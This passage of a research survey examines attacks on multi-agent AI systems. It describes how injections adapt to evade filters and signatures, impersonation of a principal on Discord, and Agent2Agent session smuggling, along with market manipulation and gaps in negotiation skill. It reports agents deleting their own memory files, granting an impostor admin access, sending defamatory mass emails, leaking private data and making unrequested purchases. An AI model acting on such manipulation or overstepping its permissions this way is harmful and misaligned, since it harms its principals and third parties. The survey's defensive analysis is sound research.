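Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested four defences on a team of six agents that analyses financial documents. They limited each agent's tools to its role and had agents sign their messages cryptographically, with a record of all contributors. They also filtered text at every agent's boundary and watched for unusual patterns of communication. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

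| Where the attack enters | Standing instructions only | Best single defence | All four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 19% | 8.4% (filtering) | 3.8% |
| Tool output | 43% | 9.5% (filtering) | 4.6% |
| Message between agents | 31% | 2.8% (signed messages) | 1.2% |
| Orchestrator's decisions | 28% | 4.5% (pattern monitoring) | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the overall rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%, although the rates in the last column average only about 3.2%. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which are old by 2026 standards.

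Paul and Nandy also used a fixed set of attacks, which they had refined against the agents' standing instructions but not against the four defences. They acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might do better, and cite a review of 78 studies, which found that adaptive attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against leading defences. KataGo's defences likewise stopped the attacks used to train them but failed against new ones.

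Signatures are also limited because they show which agent sent a message, but not whether someone had hijacked that agent first. In Google's repository, the harmful comment came from the sorting agent, so its signature would have been valid. The record of contributors could help by showing that a message drew on an outsider's text, but an agent that rejected every such message could not do much of its work.

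Lee and Tiwari tested a simpler form of provenance, a label on each message with the name of the agent that sent it. The label alone reduced the success of their attacks by only 5%. Another defence, which inserted a special symbol into text to distinguish agents' words from users' words, stopped every attack until they changed how they wrote the injected text. After that, 76% of attacks got through. The label and the symbol together blocked all their attacks, but they wrote these by hand and warn that automatically generated ones might succeed.

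Filters can look very effective against attacks that were not designed to evade them. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes attacks on a sample application in which several agents advise on home energy use. The application runs on Amazon's Bedrock platform. In one attack, a user persuaded the supervising agent to pass instructions word for word to another agent, which filed a fraudulent refund request. Amazon's built-in filter stopped all the attacks when Unit 42 turned it on, but Unit 42 had developed them with the filter off.

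### Automated attackers and stronger models

Attackers can automate how they adapt their injections. Hofer and colleagues used one language model to write injections and another to score how close the victim agent came to obeying them. The first model then revised its text based on the score. The victim agents worked in simulated offices, banks and travel services, where software checked whether they had taken the forbidden action.

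The method succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, compared with 24.1% for a method that used the model's internal gradients. Against GPT-5 it succeeded about 5% of the time, or about 30% on a measure that allows four independent attempts. These two figures must count success differently, because four attempts at 5% each could reach 20% at most. Injections that Hofer and colleagues developed on small models did not transfer to GPT-5, which suggests that an attacker needs to develop them on the target itself.

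An attacker with more control can succeed much more often. In *ECLIPSE* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the attacker could write both the user's request and the descriptions of the agent's tools. This self-refining attack succeeded on up to 96.7% of tasks, or 69.2% with a common safety filter in place.

Developers also train models to resist injection. A public challenge in 2026 tested one such model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) recounts how a software developer invited strangers to email his assistant and make it reveal the contents of a secret file. The assistant's only special protection was a few lines of instructions. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails. They posed as administrators, invented emergencies and wrote in several languages, but none got the secret.

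The result is encouraging, but the conditions favoured the defence. Irarrázaval had told the assistant not to reply to emails, although it was able to, so attackers got little feedback to improve their attacks with. After about 500 emails, the assistant wrote in its memory that it was probably the subject of a security exercise. Obvious attacks also made it more suspicious of other emails in the same batch, until Irarrázaval changed the setup to process each email separately. He credits the model's training for the result, but he tested no other model.

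If cost were no object, he would have the assistant answer every email. He thinks an attacker who can exchange 20 emails with an agent is more dangerous than one who makes 20 separate attempts.

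## Agents misled by persuasion, false identity and hard bargaining

An agent can follow its principal's instructions and still lose its principal's money. Suppose the bicycle seller's agent falsely says that another buyer has offered $90, and the buying agent responds by offering $95. The buying agent is still trying to get its principal a good price, but it believes something false. A prompt injection would instead make it follow someone else's instructions. Separating instructions from data would not protect against the lie, because the buying agent already treats the seller's claim as data.

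An adversary can also impersonate someone the victim trusts, get the victim to reveal private information, or out-bargain it. Some attacks combine these methods with injection, since an impostor's order works only if the victim believes the impostor is its principal.

### Impersonation and social pressure

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of six agents that ran around the clock, four using the model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, a lasting memory, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. The study shows what can go wrong but not how often, because the researchers were looking for individual failures. They also ignored the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, against letting untrusted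 people message an agent directly.

All the attackers were human. One changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's principal. In their existing channel, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to obey. In a new private channel, the agent could not see the earlier conversation and judged the attacker by name and tone. It deleted its own memory and configuration files and gave the impostor administrative access. A researcher later used the same trick to make the agent email all its contacts a defamatory warning about a made-up emergency.

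Storing the principal's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions would help on Discord, but Shapira and colleagues point out that other services may have no equivalent ID.

Other attackers succeeded without impersonating the principal. One agent refused to give a researcher the Social Security number in an email, but when the researcher asked for the full email, the agent sent it with the number included. The same researcher told another agent that time was short and got a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher. Someone else complained that an agent had published their name, then rejected every remedy the agent offered. The agent deleted researchers' names from its memory and agreed to leave the server, but its principal then told it to stay.

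In one case, a researcher used prompt injection to turn an agent against other agents. The researcher persuaded it to save a link to a "constitution" they had written together, then added new instructions to the document. The agent refused to follow them about half the time, but always complied after the researcher reworded them. It emailed a second agent to try to make that agent shut down, and shared the document with a third without being asked.

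Agents also affected each other in less hostile ways. A researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages, and they did so for about an hour, using up their principal's computing resources. In another case, one agent taught a second to download research papers and warned it that a researcher's requests looked like social engineering. The second agent promised to refuse such requests in future, but the researchers found no lasting record of the promise in its memory.

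Several attacks failed. An agent refused to post a message designed to spread malicious instructions to other agents, even when the researcher encoded the instructions or put them in an image. Agents also refused to forge an email's sender or edit stored emails. Two agents rejected a false claim that an impostor had taken over their principal's accounts. But they checked the claim by messaging the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen, and a real thief could have sent the same reassuring answer. A reliable check would have used a channel outside those accounts.

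### Trust built over a conversation

An adversary agent can hold a long conversation and adjust its approach after each reply. Unit 42 at Palo Alto Networks demonstrated this in an attack it calls agent session smuggling. The attack uses Agent2Agent, a standard that lets agents from different organisations work together and remember earlier messages in a session. It exploits the agents' trust in each other, not a flaw in the standard.

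In the demonstration, a user asks a financial assistant for news about the AI market, and the assistant passes the request to a research agent that the attacker controls. Before sending the news, the research agent asks a series of apparently harmless questions, and the assistant gradually reveals its instructions, tools and earlier conversation with the user. In a second demonstration, the research agent slips in instructions that make the assistant buy ten shares. The user would normally see only the news summary at the end.

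The first demonstration relies mainly on deception and the second mainly on injection. Both are proofs of concept from a security company. Unit 42 did not measure how often the attack works and had not seen it used in practice.

Unit 42 considers confirmation by a person the best defence against harmful actions, provided the person is asked through a channel the model cannot influence, such as a phone notification. It also recommends that agents prove their identity with cryptographic signatures, though a hijacked agent would still pass that check. Another proposal is to end a conversation that strays from the user's request. That might catch a share purchase during a search for news, but plausible follow-up questions would be harder to detect.

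In *ConVerse*, Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2025) measured how well this kind of attack works. They had seven models act as assistants to users who were planning travel, buying a home or choosing insurance. Each assistant dealt with a hostile agent that posed as a service provider. According to *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), which uses the same test, the hostile agent does its legitimate job while looking for chances to attack, and drops an attempt after a few turns if the assistant resists.

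Attempts to extract private information succeeded 37% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Attempts to make the assistant do something harmful or choose an unsuitable option succeeded 2% to 60% of the time. More capable models were better at completing the users' tasks but also leaked more private information.

The assistants had to share some information about their users and withhold the rest. For example, an estate agent may need to know that a family wants a guest room, but not who visits, how often and from where. The hostile agent asked for unnecessary details like these on the pretext that they would help it find a better home.

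### False claims in simulated markets

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which customers' agents ordered from restaurants and hired contractors through the businesses' agents. To test how well the customers' agents resisted manipulation, they gave one business a dishonest description. Different versions contained fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or injected instructions to choose that business.

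Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although a strongly worded injection raised Gemini's average payments to the dishonest restaurant to 1.6 out of 3. Injections often made GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, send every payment to the dishonest business. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the two small models. But the descriptions were fixed, and the businesses' agents did not learn from experience, so the results don't show how Sonnet 4.5 would fare against an agent that had practised on it.

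A business could also gain an unfair advantage without lying. Customers' agents chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though only 4.5-fold in GPT-4.1's best case. Sellers could therefore profit more from replying faster than from improving their prices or products.

Longer lists of businesses also led to worse choices. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. An adversary might exploit this by flooding a market with listings.

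Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, attacked shopping agents in a replica of an online shop by planting instructions in places that ordinary sellers and reviewers can edit. No agent carried out these attacks, but a seller's agent could post the same text. The victims were two browsing systems, each tested with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the four combinations, the planted instructions succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs.

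The researchers grouped the attacks by who was harmed. Attacks on sellers, such as fraudulent cancellations, succeeded in 57% to 60% of runs, and attacks on users succeeded in about 50%. Nearly all of them also harmed the platform, for example by bypassing its permission rules. Attacks on users disrupted the shopping task in only 19% of runs, so a user who checked only that the task was finished would often miss the attack.

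Instructions to buy a particular product worked 71% to 79% of the time when the user wanted that kind of product, but only 28% to 31% of the time when the user wanted a different kind. In a small experiment, Wang, Li and colleagues added false promotional claims to the picture of a 15-pack of Diet Pepsi and changed nothing else. The share of agents choosing that pack rose from 10% to 77%. When the pack also had a low rating, 23% chose it.

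### What a weaker negotiator costs its principal

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate prices for real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. To measure the cost of using a weaker model, they compared the prices it reached when negotiating with DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, to the prices reached when DeepSeek-R1 played both sides. The comparison covers 39 negotiations in which every pairing of models reached a deal.

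| Weaker model | Extra paid as buyer | Lower price received as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% | 6.9% |

These are percentages of the sale price. The seller's loss would be a larger share of its profit, because its costs stay the same.

Anthropic found a similar gap with real goods in Project Deal. For the same item, agents using the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers than agents using Claude Haiku 4.5. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

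Participants rated the two models' deals about equally fair, averaging 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 meant a fair deal. Of the 28 participants who compared their results from both models, 11 still preferred Haiku's. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its prices. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which tests agents on negotiating purchases and scheduling meetings, found that instructions to act in the user's best interest helped but were not enough.

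Much of a stronger model's advantage in negotiation may come from making fewer mistakes rather than from outwitting its opponent. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this but did not reliably use it to get better deals, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, found that more capable models gained more and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off.

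Some of these mistakes are easy to prevent. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 12% of deals and GPT-3.5 in 6%. A spending limit enforced by payment software would block such purchases, even if the agent had agreed to them.

An agent can stay within its spending limit and still overpay. Some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the list price, often after telling the seller how much they could spend. Buyers with larger budgets also negotiated smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since a buyer with little money can accept only low prices. But agents also tended to stop bargaining once the price was within budget. A principal might do better to give the agent a lower target price and have the payment software enforce the true limit.

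### Exploitation or ordinary competition?

If exploitation means benefiting from a weakness in how another agent chooses its actions, a stronger model exploits a weaker one whenever that weakness gets it a better price. Skilled negotiators exploit people by the same definition. People already pay for better lawyers and estate agents, and most would call that competition. Both principals can also gain from a sale even if one gains more. For example, a seller who accepts $38 for a broken bicycle may still be happy to be rid of it.

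But competition protects people only if they can tell when they are getting a bad deal. Project Deal's participants had no reason to switch to better negotiators, because the deals seemed fair to them. Zhu and colleagues call negotiation between agents an "imbalanced game" and warn that losses could add up for consumers who use small models on their own devices while merchants use large ones.

Researchers also disagree on which sales tactics count as attacks. Gomaa and colleagues include upselling, such as offering a home buyer expensive extras by saying they suit "tech professionals". A human salesperson might do the same, and Gomaa and colleagues acknowledge that the line between legitimate and malicious requests is ambiguous. Bansal and colleagues treat fake awards as manipulation but describe the buying agent's preference for first offers as a bias, although a seller can profit from either.

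Asking whether a tactic would work against a competent negotiator may help distinguish ordinary bargaining from exploitation. Patience often would, so it looks like ordinary bargaining. But a seller's agent might refuse three times only because it has learned that a particular buyer then raises its offer. This tactic involves no lie and may break no rule, but it is closer to exploitation because, like the attacks on KataGo, it depends on a flaw that a better player would not have.

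Verified identities and reviews can expose a lie, but they don't close a gap in bargaining skill. Bansal and colleagues favour keeping people in control of high-stakes purchases. A request for approval would probably stop an unwanted share purchase, but it would help less against a poor price, since Project Deal's participants would probably have approved the deals they later rated as fair. Developers could detect a skill gap before release by testing an agent against strong and hostile counterparts and comparing its prices with those a stronger model gets for the same goods.
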